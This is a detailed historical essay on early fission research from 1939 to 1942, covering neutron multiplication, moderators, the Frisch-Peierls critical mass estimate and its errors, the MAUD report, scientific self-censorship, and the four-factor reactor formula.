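A chain reaction in natural uranium requires ν to be above 1, but this is not sufficient, because many of the neutrons that uranium absorbs do not cause fission. Some enter uranium-238 and turn it into uranium-239, which decays with a half-life of 23 minutes. In *Simple Capture of Neutrons by Uranium*, Anderson and Fermi (1939) measured this loss by counting the decays of the 23-minute substance and comparing them with the number of slow neutrons that had produced it. A reactor designer needs to know η (eta), the number of fission neutrons produced for each neutron absorbed in the uranium, with or without fission. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, η is "somewhat smaller" than ν. In natural uranium, it is a little over half of ν.

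Modern cross sections show where the difference comes from. For a slow neutron, a uranium-235 nucleus has a cross section of about 585 barns for fission and 99 barns for absorption without fission. Uranium-238 has 2.68 barns for absorption and practically none for fission. In natural uranium 0.72 percent of the atoms are uranium-235, so for the average atom

fission: 0.0072 × 585 ≈ 4.21 barns

all absorption: 0.0072 × (585 + 99) + 0.9928 × 2.68 ≈ 7.58 barns

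η = ν × 4.21 ÷ 7.58 = 2.42 × 0.555 ≈ 1.34.

Of every 1,000 slow neutrons absorbed in natural uranium, 555 cause fission, 94 are captured by uranium-235 without fission, and 351 are captured by uranium-238. The 555 fissions release about 1,340 neutrons, of which 1,000 must be absorbed in uranium as slow neutrons to keep the reaction steady. The other 340, roughly a quarter, can be lost to capture while slowing down, absorption in the moderator and impurities, and leakage from the surface.

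The margin depends heavily on ν, as the same sum with the values reported in 1939 shows:

| ν | η in natural uranium | Share of new neutrons that can be lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 1.00 | none |
| 2 (Szilard and Zinn) | 1.11 | 10 percent |
| 2.42 (modern) | 1.34 | 26 percent |
| 3.5 (Halban, Joliot and Kowarski) | 1.94 | 49 percent |

Nobody could have drawn up this table in the spring of 1939, because the factor of 0.555 was not yet known. But it supports Weart's description of the Columbia estimate as making a chain reaction look only barely possible. With the French figure, a chain reaction would be possible even if half of the neutrons were wasted.

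Anderson, Fermi and Szilard measured η more directly that summer, with a method that avoided the problem of symmetry. They filled a tank with 540 litres of a manganese sulphate solution. Slow neutrons make manganese radioactive, so the experimenters could stir the solution after each run and measure the average radioactivity of the whole tank from one sample. A neutron source of 2.3 grams of radium and 250 grams of beryllium stood in the middle, surrounded by 52 tall cans. The manganese became about 10 percent more radioactive when the cans held a total of about 200 kilograms of uranium oxide than when they were empty.

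They also needed to know how many slow neutrons the uranium had absorbed. For this they filled some of the cans with a mixture of sand and manganese powder that absorbed slow neutrons just as strongly as the oxide did, and measured how radioactive the powder became. The answer was about half as many neutrons as the source emitted. For every 100 neutrons from the source, the balance is

absorbed by the solution: 110

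absorbed by the uranium as slow neutrons: 50

released by the uranium: 110 + 50 − 100 = 60

released per slow neutron absorbed: 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2.

This sum leaves out the neutrons that uranium captured before they had fully slowed down. These captures cause no fission, so the uranium must have released enough extra neutrons to make up for them. Anderson and colleagues thought that allowing for these captures would raise the result to "perhaps 1.5", which corresponds to about 15 captures per 100 source neutrons. The modern value of 1.34 lies between their two figures.

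The same bookkeeping suggests what went wrong in Paris. The French solution contained about 70 hydrogen atoms for each uranium atom. With modern cross sections, an excess of 5 percent means that the uranium absorbed about 30 slow neutrons for every 100 from the source and released about 35, or 1.2 per absorption and 2.1 per fission. If the uranium captured another 10 neutrons while they were still slowing down, the figure per fission rises to about 2.7. The French therefore seem to have counted their neutrons quite well. Much of the error probably came from converting the count into neutrons per fission, which required knowing what share of absorptions end in fission. Measuring η, the number of neutrons released per absorption, avoids that conversion and is more useful for building a reactor.

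### Why ordinary water fails

Anderson and colleagues concluded in July that a chain reaction would work if something could slow the neutrons without absorbing many of them. They wrote that it was an open question whether water could do this. Water was the obvious choice because it is very cheap and its hydrogen slows neutrons better than any other element. A hydrogen nucleus weighs about the same as a neutron, so it can take nearly all of the neutron's energy in one collision.

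But hydrogen also absorbs slow neutrons, with a cross section of about a third of a barn per atom. Using less water reduces this loss but increases another. At certain energies between fast and slow, called resonances, the cross section of uranium-238 rises to thousands of barns. A neutron passes through these energies as it slows down, and the less hydrogen there is, the more likely it is to meet uranium-238 while at one of them. Anderson and colleagues reasoned that as the proportion of hydrogen falls, neutron production divided by total absorption must rise to a maximum and then fall, but they could not tell whether the maximum was above 1.

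It is possible to work this out today. For a uniform mixture, k∞ is approximately η multiplied by the share of neutrons that escape the resonances and by the share of slow neutrons that uranium absorbs rather than hydrogen. With n hydrogen atoms for each uranium atom, the last of these is 7.58 ÷ (7.58 + 0.33n). The shares that escape the resonances come from an empirical formula that reactor physicists fitted later, so the results are rough:

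| Hydrogen atoms per uranium atom | Share that escape the resonances | Share of slow neutrons absorbed by uranium | k∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 (the Paris tank) | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 17 (the Columbia tank) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

The maximum is a little over 0.8, well short of 1. Fast neutrons split a few uranium-238 nuclei, which adds a few percent at most. Gathering the uranium into lumps helps more, because many neutrons can then slow down in the water between the lumps without meeting any uranium. Kowarski and Perrin suspected this in April. But even the best arrangement of natural uranium in ordinary water falls just short of 1. A moderator that absorbs fewer neutrons than hydrogen does can make up the difference, and by 1942 Fermi had suitable graphite.

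The French error mattered because it made a design that cannot work look easy. If ν had been 3.5, the best mixture in the table would have had a k∞ of about 1.2, and anyone with enough uranium oxide and water could have built a reactor.

### What people did with the number

The French were the first to act on their result. During April they outlined what a reactor would look like, and Perrin estimated that it would need more than fifteen tonnes of uranium oxide. Joliot did not want patents, partly because of his politics and partly because the Curies had always left practical applications to others. Perrin persuaded him that without patents a powerful company, perhaps a foreign one, could gain control of nuclear energy. The team filed three patents in the name of the national research fund, covering energy production (1 May), keeping the reaction steady (2 May) and explosive charges (4 May).

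Controlling a chain reaction was already a practical concern. In *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus*, Adler and von Halban (1939) took it as shown that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction to seem possible, and discussed the danger that a system rich in uranium might explode. They proposed using cadmium to prevent this, and von Halban imagined sheets of it sliding in and out of the uranium.

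On the same day as the third patent, Joliot wrote to Union Minière, the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo. He was in Brussels on 8 May, and by the 13th he had a draft agreement for five tonnes of uranium oxide to test and fifty more if the test succeeded. Nobody ever signed the final contract, but in early June the company lent a gram of radium and delivered the first five tonnes of oxide, which it had kept as a by-product of its radium business. Delime quotes the French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, who thought the company may have delayed the contract because British scientists had told it in early May how important uranium might be.

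In Britain, G. P. Thomson read the French paper published in April and decided to warn the government and start experiments with uranium. He and two colleagues published their own fission paper in *Nature* within about three weeks, judging by the references collected in JF Ptak Science Books' *Louis Turner's Review of Published Work on Nuclear Fission, 1934-1940*. In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. Independently and at almost the same time, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about the prospect of a new explosive. Their letter is dated 24 April, two days after the French paper appeared. Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists also wrote to their Academy of Sciences about uranium around this time, though Weart says only that the French news may have prompted them.

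Thomson had heard the idea from Szilard years earlier and shown no interest. The basic reasoning had not changed since then, but Szilard had had no measured value to use in his formula for the critical size. By late April 1939 a physicist could put a figure from *Nature* into a calculation much like Szilard's and get an answer in tonnes of uranium oxide, which a ministry could buy or try to stop another country from buying. A figure with a stated uncertainty is also much easier to check than a suggestion, and Thomson had the means to check this one.

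The politics had also changed, and it is hard to separate their effect from that of the measurement. German troops had marched into Prague on 15 March, and by April many people in Britain and France expected a war. A physicist who would have kept quiet about a speculative explosive in 1934 had good reason to write to the authorities in 1939, whatever the value of ν. Still, the first French paper, published three days after the invasion, reported that fission releases neutrons, and the letters that Weart traces followed the second paper, five weeks later. This suggests that the value of ν was part of the reason for the letters.

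The French estimate was too high, and this may have helped prompt the approaches to European governments. The Columbia estimate of about two neutrons per fission, which leaves much less room for neutron losses, had been in print for a week when the French paper appeared, but Weart does not trace any such approach to the Columbia figure. This is weak evidence, since the *Physical Review* had to cross the Atlantic by ship and many European readers had probably not seen it yet.

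## April 1939 to 1941: Why many experts still doubted, and how the evidence left public view

By the end of April 1939 the German education ministry had held a conference on uranium and decided to secure all the country's stocks. A British minister had asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much as they could from Belgium. But Niels Bohr, who understood fission as well as anyone, thought that nobody could realistically build a bomb. His doubts came from an argument about isotopes that he had first made in February.

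### The rare isotope

Both fast and slow neutrons split uranium, whereas only fast ones split thorium. At the resonance energies in between, uranium captured many more neutrons but did not split any more often. Bohr concluded that uranium's two main isotopes behave differently. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons at those energies and, like thorium, splits only when a fast one hits it. Slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up just one in 140 uranium atoms.

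Bohr and John Wheeler, a young physicist at Princeton, published the full theory in September. A nucleus has to stretch a certain distance before it will divide, which in uranium takes about 6 million electronvolts. A captured neutron supplies energy by becoming bound, even if it arrives with almost no speed, and it supplies more if it can pair up with another neutron. Uranium-235 has 143 neutrons, so a new one completes a pair and supplies about 6.5 million electronvolts, which is enough. Uranium-238 has 146, all already paired, so a new one supplies only about 4.8 million and can split the nucleus only if its motion provides the remaining million or more.

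Fermi had guessed that uranium-238 was responsible. To settle the matter, Alfred Nier of the University of Minnesota separated tiny samples of the isotopes, and John Dunning's group at Columbia tested them with neutrons. By March 1940 they had shown conclusively that Bohr was right, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a web history of the bomb.

This changed little for a reactor, because a moderator could still slow the neutrons until they split the uranium-235 in natural uranium. It mattered much more for a bomb. In a lump of natural uranium, fast neutrons mostly hit uranium-238 and soon lose so much energy that they can no longer split it, and it then absorbs most of them. A moderator avoids this problem, but slow neutrons take too long to produce a large explosion. A bomb therefore seemed to need nearly pure uranium-235, which is chemically identical to uranium-238 and only about 1 percent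 lighter. Bohr discussed this at Princeton on 16 April with Wheeler, Wigner, Placzek and others. Badash and colleagues quote his conclusion: "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb."

The same finding also suggested that a bomb was possible. Neutrons of any speed can split uranium-235, and a pure sample contains no uranium-238 to absorb them, so a large enough lump ought to explode.

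### Reactors, bombs and the opinions of 1939

At the American Physical Society's meeting in Washington at the end of April, Bohr publicly insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. Lars Onsager of Yale had suggested separating the isotopes by thermal diffusion, which might yield enough uranium-235 to wreck New York. Wendell Furry of Harvard agreed that a mass a yard across would "tear a very large hole in the landscape", but thought this very unlikely to happen and called talk of blowing up the world "eyewash".

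A ball of uranium a yard across weighs about 7.5 tonnes. Furry probably chose that size because it was vivid, and nobody at the meeting seems to have tried to work out the smallest ball that would explode.

People who gave opinions that year were often talking about different things. The table separates what they thought about reactors from what they thought about bombs, using the accounts of Badash and colleagues and of Weart:

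| Date in 1939 | Who | On a reactor | On a bomb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late March | Szilard, writing to the physicist Victor Weisskopf | – | Probably too heavy for an aeroplane, but a boat could carry it |
| April | Joliot's group in Paris | Industrial power was the nearer prospect | Many years away, if it ever came |
| April | Bohr | – | Possible in theory, but would take a whole country's effort |
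| Late April | G. P. Thomson in London | About an even chance | Far less likely |
| June | Siegfried Flügge in Berlin | – | A large enough mass would explode with great violence |
| June | Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham | A chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely | Would need separated uranium-235, which was improbable |
| By September | Henry Tizard, chief scientific adviser to the British government | – | Nobody could make one |
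| By September | Frederick Lindemann of Oxford | – | Agreed with Tizard |

Most of the scepticism concerned bombs, and those who compared bombs with reactors thought a reactor more likely. Tizard and Lindemann usually disagreed, so their shared scepticism must have carried some weight in London. Lindemann had also persuaded his friend Winston Churchill to pass this view on to the air minister. Weart thinks the French were entirely right about the kind of bomb people then imagined, which would have used tons of natural uranium.

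Flügge wrote an article, in the journal that had published Hahn's discovery, about whether nuclear energy had practical uses. He calculated that a chain reaction would transform all the available uranium in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. This alarmed scientists abroad because it showed that physicists in Berlin were thinking about explosions. But hot uranium would fly apart in about the same time, so a reaction this slow would probably have stopped early.

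### Einstein's letter

That summer Szilard and Wigner wanted to keep the uranium ore of the Belgian Congo away from Germany. Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so they visited him on Long Island and told him about the chain reaction, which he had not heard of. They later decided to write to President Roosevelt instead, and Szilard drafted the letter, dated 2 August 1939. It described a bomb that might destroy a whole port if carried there by boat, but might well be too heavy for an aircraft. Its requests were modest, mainly that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep the government and the physicists in touch.

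The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October, and Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards. When it met ten days later, an Army officer argued that morale won wars, not new weapons. He agreed to provide money after Wigner suggested that, in that case, Congress could cut the Army's budget. The $6,000 came early in 1940. After that, Weart writes, the committee was "all but inactive". *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts American spending up to late 1942 at $15 million, less than a hundredth of what the government spent in the next three years.

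### How much uranium-235?

Frisch had moved to Birmingham in the summer of 1939, and the war kept him there. He and Peierls, a theorist from Berlin, were officially enemy aliens, but the authorities let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar. Peierls had already published a formula for the critical size of a lump in which fast neutrons sustain the chain reaction, but had not put numbers into it. According to Reed's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), around February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235.

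In Washington, Bohr had already described the explosion, but nobody seems to have calculated how much uranium-235 it would take. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* states that the use of nearly pure uranium-235 in a bomb "apparently has not so far been seriously considered".

No one had measured how pure uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons. Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that almost every collision would cause fission, and they took the fission cross section to be 10 barns. They set ν at 2.3 and the density at 15 grams per cubic centimetre. They ignored scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus without splitting it. With these values the critical radius is 0.8 times the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. The calculation goes like this:

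mean free path = 1 ÷ (3.84 × 10²² nuclei per cubic centimetre × 10⁻²³ square centimetres) ≈ 2.6 centimetres

critical radius = 0.8 × 2.6 ≈ 2.1 centimetres

critical mass = 4/3 × π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 580 grams

They rounded this to 600 grams and suggested about a kilogram for a bomb.

The reaction would also be fast enough. A fast neutron covers 2.6 centimetres in under three billionths of a second, so the 80 or so doublings needed to split a whole kilogram would take about a fifth of a millionth of a second. For a ball of 4.7 kilograms they predicted an energy of 4 × 10²⁰ ergs, equal to about 10,000 tons of TNT. (Many copies of the memorandum print a figure a hundred times larger, which *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) identifies as a copying error.)

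According to Shifman (2020), in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age*, Peierls said that a separation plant would be worth building even if it cost as much as a battleship. The remark comes from a retelling in dialogue, so its wording is doubtful.

### The error, and why the conclusion survived it

The modern critical mass is about 46 kilograms, nearly eighty times their figure. In *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021) attributes the error to their fission cross section, which was too large. The actual value is about 1.2 barns. A Paris measurement of 10 to 11 barns for fast neutrons in natural uranium seems to have influenced them, but it counted all collisions, most of which only scatter the neutron. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is harsher. It calls their fission cross section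 an invention twenty times larger than the known value, and notes that physicists already knew scattering was large.

The two mistakes partly cancelled. Scattering reduces the critical mass, because a neutron that bounces around inside the lump takes longer to escape. With the correct fission cross section and density but no scattering, their method would have given about 190 kilograms, four times the correct figure.

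Bohr and Wheeler's paper already included a measured fission cross section. Merle Tuve's group in Washington had used neutrons too slow to split uranium-238 and found about 0.003 barns for the average atom of natural uranium. Since all of those fissions occur in uranium-235, its cross section would be about 0.4 barns, which is about a third of the true value. Frisch and Peierls knew the paper but apparently missed the measurement.

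To see how much this mattered, compare the results with the separation plant that Frisch and Peierls proposed, a system of 100,000 tubes producing 100 grams a day. The last row uses a formula that Los Alamos adopted in 1943, with ν at 2.3 and a modern value for scattering:

| Fission cross section | Critical mass | Time to produce it at 100 grams a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 barns, with no scattering (Frisch and Peierls) | 0.6 kilograms | 6 days |
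| 1.2 barns (modern) | 46 kilograms | 15 months |
| 0.4 barns (from Tuve's measurement) | about 750 kilograms | about 20 years |

Their conclusion still held, partly because much of it did not depend on the cross section. Since each fission releases more than one neutron and pure uranium-235 contains nothing that absorbs many of them, some finite amount had to be critical. An aircraft could still carry 46 kilograms. But the error made the separation look far too easy. They chose a form of thermal diffusion that the Munich chemist Klaus Clusius and others had developed, and Ord notes that thermal diffusion could not produce weapons-grade uranium by itself. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), an earlier paper by Reed, still calls the analysis "fundamentally sound".

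They were also lucky that their error made a bomb look easier to build. If they had used Tuve's figure, they would have told the government that a bomb needed twenty years of production, and Britain, in the middle of a war, might reasonably have dropped the idea.

Frisch and Peierls named the critical size as the only uncertainty and pointed out that a small separated sample would settle it. But they wrote that they were "fairly confident" it was about a pound, and nothing they had measured justified that confidence.

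### From Birmingham to Washington

Mark Oliphant, who headed physics at Birmingham, sent the memorandum to Tizard. Tizard doubted that anyone could make a bomb, but he asked Thomson to form a committee. The committee was called MAUD after people misunderstood a mention of Maud Ray, Bohr's housekeeper, in a telegram. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were enemy aliens, so Thomson made them consultants.

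James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and a member of the committee, remembered Tuve's measurement and saw that 10 barns was far too high. He also suspected that Tuve's value was too low. A uranium nucleus has an area of about 1.7 barns, and Bohr expected fission cross sections to be no larger than that, so the true value could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 1.7 barns. Chadwick therefore started a programme at the Liverpool cyclotron, with Frisch's help, to measure the cross sections properly.

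The committee reported in the summer of 1941. Its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief", according to the Nuclear Museum's *MAUD report*, but now thought that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a bomb equal to 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated the critical mass at 9 kilograms, or 43 on pessimistic assumptions. Those assumptions were a fission cross section only a quarter lower (1.5 barns instead of 2), somewhat fewer neutrons per fission and less scattering, which together made the mass almost five times larger. The modern value is 46 kilograms, just above the pessimistic estimate.

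Ord writes that the American programme did not consider a bomb of uranium-235 and fast neutrons for two years, until the British explained it. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, Compton listed scattering radioactive material from aircraft first among the military uses of a chain reaction, and thought it might be available soonest. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American war research, received a draft of the MAUD report in July 1941. Briggs also had a copy, but filed it without showing it to the scientists on his committee. Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told Ernest Lawrence about the results directly.

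In October James Chadwick told two American visitors that, given pure uranium-235, there was a 99 percent chance of producing an explosion. His estimate did not include the chance of obtaining the uranium-235, which Bohr had thought would take a country's whole effort. On 6 November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that fission bombs might decide military action within a few years. Its committee, chaired by the physicist Arthur Compton, thought the critical mass could be anything from 2 to 100 kilograms. Mark Chadwick quotes the committee's conclusion that a bomb was "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". Both reports helped to launch the Manhattan Project in the summer of 1942, before anyone had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction.

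### The first attempt at secrecy

Szilard had wanted to keep such results from Germany since the start of 1939. On 2 February he sent Joliot the same warning about bombs that he had given Fermi. He added that American physicists might agree to stop publishing, and promised to cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French published their first paper.

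By then the Columbia group had found neutrons too. Szilard and Edward Teller urged Fermi to keep the results secret. He disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and the *Physical Review* held back the group's papers. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that the most important figure, the number of neutrons per fission, was still unpublished.

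On 31 March Weisskopf cabled Halban in Paris with a proposal that Szilard had helped to draft. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that each discovery had a date, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft in Britain quickly agreed to help, as did Tuve's laboratory in Washington. Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate.

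The French refused. Around 5 April they cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news agency had already reported neutrons from fission in February. Szilard replied that those were only the delayed neutrons, which were harmless. Joliot's last cable read "QUESTION STUDIED MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW".

Weart lists several reasons for this answer. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues needed priority to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. German and Soviet physicists also surely understood the importance of chain reactions already. Most of these reasons were fair, but the paper the French sent to *Nature* at about the same time contained their estimate of ν, and British and German physicists wrote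 to their governments soon after it appeared. Weart judges that Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success".

When war began in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors, and Fermi reluctantly kept back a measurement on carbon. In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element, now called plutonium, that slow neutrons could split. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it.

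On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley that they had made neptunium, the step before plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission, but others had, and protests came from as far away as Britain. Meanwhile Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors from a subcommittee of the National Research Council, asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee released harmless papers and circulated the others privately, and he promised the authors eventual publication with the original dates. The editors agreed. Lawrence told Breit that he would have objected six months earlier, but France was now falling. Within a few weeks physicists had imposed full censorship on themselves, without any order from the government.

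### What an outsider could still learn

In June 1940, a careful reader of the journals knew nearly as much as the people doing the work. Smyth lists three questions that even they could not yet answer: whether a chain reaction would work under any circumstances, whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale, and whether manufacturers could supply sufficiently pure moderators and other materials.

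Published papers already included the measurements of ν, the theory of uranium-235 and Nier's confirmation of it. They also included Peierls's formula for the critical size and Tuve's cross section, and anyone who combined the two would have concluded that a bomb needed hundreds of kilograms of uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls worried that any rumour linking isotope separation with a bomb might set a German scientist thinking. American newspapers had reported that link in the spring of 1939, but not the small critical mass that made it urgent.

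Some papers on fission continued to appear. The bibliography that JF Ptak Science Books reproduces lists American articles from the second half of 1940 on how uranium-238 captures neutrons and how far fission fragments travel. A German journal was still publishing work on fission products in 1943. These papers helped readers understand fission but did not answer Smyth's questions. After mid-1940, outsiders could no longer follow the results that would, such as measurements of how many neutrons carbon absorbs or how close a pile was to sustaining a chain reaction.

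Even published results could go unnoticed. Ord finds that Soviet physicists missed the neptunium paper for three years, until spies drew their attention to plutonium.

Soviet physicists noticed that well-known names had vanished from the journals and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. Ord dates this to 1940, although the best-known case is a letter that the physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942. A reader could tell from the missing names that American physicists were taking a bomb seriously, but not whether they had found that one would work.

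## 1940 to December 1942: From test piles to the first self-sustaining reaction

Ordinary water had failed as a moderator because its hydrogen absorbs too many neutrons, and by July 1939 Fermi and Szilard were considering carbon instead. Carbon slows neutrons poorly because its nucleus, which is twelve times as heavy as a neutron, takes only a little energy in each collision. A fast neutron needs more than a hundred collisions to slow down in carbon, compared with about eighteen in hydrogen. Carbon could therefore work only if it absorbed almost no neutrons, and the best available figure for its absorption was an upper limit of 10 millibarns (thousandths of a barn) per atom.

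The main alternative was heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron and absorb very few others. But only one plant, in Norway, made it in any quantity, about 20 litres a year. Szilard wrote to Fermi that heavy water should perhaps be the favourite until they knew more about carbon, but he wanted a large test of carbon at once because carbon would be much more convenient. Fermi's student Anderson calls this a gamble in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*. Szilard had no hard evidence that graphite would work, but argued that assuming otherwise would be too risky.

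### Szilard's paper and the Columbia measurement

In February 1940, Szilard finished a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite. According to Weart, Szilard included elaborate calculations and concluded that there was a strong possibility such a reactor would work. He sent the paper to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor not to print it yet. The government had still not paid the $6,000 it had promised, and by his own account Szilard also used the paper to put pressure on Washington. Einstein wrote a letter saying the paper would appear in due course if the government was not interested. The uranium committee then met and asked Szilard to hold the paper back. The money reached Columbia soon afterwards.

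The paper could not settle whether graphite would work, because Szilard still had only the upper limit for carbon. By the spring, cartons of graphite bricks were arriving at Columbia. Anderson remembered a ton and a half, while *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) puts it at four tons. Anderson and Fermi stacked the bricks into a pile, put a neutron source inside and slid rhodium foils into slots to measure the neutron density. Rhodium loses half its radioactivity in 44 seconds, and the counter was down the hall in Fermi's office, so they had to get each foil there within 20 seconds. Anderson removed the source on a signal, and Fermi grabbed the foil and ran to the counter.

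Measurements of this kind give the diffusion length L, which describes how far slow neutrons spread through graphite before it absorbs them. If N is the number of atoms per cubic centimetre, σs the cross section for scattering and σa the one for absorption, then

L² = 1 ÷ (3 N² σs σa).

In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption cross-section as 3.0 millibarns. Anderson wrote that this made graphite "the obvious choice". With the scattering value then in use, about 4 barns, an absorption of 3 millibarns gives a diffusion length of about 65 centimetres, while 9 millibarns gives about 38. Szilard proposed keeping the absorption figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, who ran physics at Columbia, eventually asked Fermi to agree.

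### The measurement in Heidelberg

German physicists were asking the same question. Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, had estimated carbon's absorption at 3 millibarns. In June 1940 Walther Bothe of Heidelberg tested a rough cube of impure graphite and thought the result good enough to continue. In January 1941 Bothe and Peter Jensen repeated the experiment more carefully with graphite from the Siemens company, probably the purest made in bulk in Germany. They built a graphite sphere 110 centimetres across, with a neutron source in the middle, and lowered it into a tank of water. They measured the neutron density inside with and without a layer of cadmium around the sphere. The difference came from slow neutrons drifting in from the water, and it showed how quickly the graphite absorbed them.

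Heisenberg's estimate implied a diffusion length of 61 centimetres. Bothe and Jensen found 36, which meant an absorption of about 9.2 millibarns. To find out how much of this came from impurities, they burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the ash. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, so they attributed the remaining 7.5, give or take 1, to carbon itself. Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a graphite reactor would stop multiplying neutrons at 7.8 millibarns. Bothe and Jensen concluded that even carbon free of mineral impurities could hardly serve as a moderator without enriched uranium.

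The missing impurity was boron, which absorbs slow neutrons so strongly that one part per million by weight increases the absorption of pure carbon by roughly a fifth. Much of the boron escapes when graphite burns, for reasons that chemists worked out only in the 1950s. Bothe had reasoned that anything able to survive the graphite furnace would also survive burning at a much lower temperature. Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen suspected within three months that boron was escaping, and by March 1942 he had found about seven boron atoms per million in the Siemens graphite. In its February 1942 report on the project, the German army had accepted that boron had probably raised Bothe's figure, but it considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce, and the Germans concentrated on heavy water.

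In January 1941, the same month as Bothe, Fermi ran into the same puzzle. He tested the ash of graphite from the Speer Carbon Company and found less than half the absorption that its boron content should have caused. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping as vapour. The manufacturers' physicist, Herbert MacPherson, replied, much as Bothe might have, that such a loss would be small.

After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe for Germany's neglect of graphite, and many historians have followed this account. Park and colleagues checked it by recalculating the wartime data. Both sides had relied on a scattering cross section for carbon of about 4 barns, from a Columbia experiment of 1935, when it should have been 4.9. This made their absorption figures about 20 percent too high:

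| Graphite | Wartime absorption (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| National Carbon, ordinary grade (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| U.S. Graphite | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Speer | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| National Carbon, purified grade (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 |

The American rows date from 1942, when Fermi's group repeated the work. Park and colleagues think the graphite in the 1940 experiment probably came from U.S. Graphite, in which case it absorbed about 5.2 millibarns and the published value of 3.0 was about 40 percent too low. They attribute the error to a flaw in the method, which used cadmium to separate slow neutrons from faster ones. Bothe's value was therefore badly wrong for carbon, though fairly close for the graphite he tested. Fermi was almost right about carbon but underestimated how much his graphite absorbed, an error that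 did less harm because it encouraged him to continue.

Weart suggests that publishing the Columbia value might have changed the course of the war by leading Germany back to graphite. It would certainly have made Bothe doubt the figure of 7.5. But the German army already knew about the boron, and German steelmakers were desperately short of coke, the raw material for graphite. The argument is more persuasive for Britain and the Soviet Union, whose physicists also considered carbon an unlikely choice.

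### Four factors

Knowing how much carbon absorbs was not enough to predict whether a reactor would work. Physicists came to write k∞ as a product:

k∞ = η · ε · p · f

Each factor describes one stage in the life of a generation of neutrons. The values below are for one of the lattices in Fermi's first reactor, with lumps of uranium oxide in purified graphite:

| Factor | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
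| η | Fission neutrons produced for each slow neutron absorbed in the uranium | 1.34 |
| ε (fast fission factor) | The increase from fast neutrons that split uranium-238 before they slow down | 1.03 |
| p (resonance escape probability) | The share of neutrons that slow down without uranium-238 capturing them on the way | 0.866 |
| f (thermal utilisation factor) | The share of slow neutrons absorbed in uranium instead of graphite or impurities | 0.869 |

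The value of f comes from the group's own report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), which also gives a k∞ of 1.039 for this lattice. The value of η comes from the modern cross sections used earlier for natural uranium, and 1.03 is a typical textbook figure for ε. The report does not list p, so the table shows the value that makes the product of the four factors equal the reported k∞.

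Suppose uranium absorbs 1,000 slow neutrons. They cause fissions that release 1,340 fast ones, and fast fission raises the total to about 1,380. Uranium-238 captures about 185 of them at its resonances. The remaining 1,195 or so become slow. Graphite and impurities absorb about 156 of these, and uranium absorbs the other 1,039, which begin the next generation.

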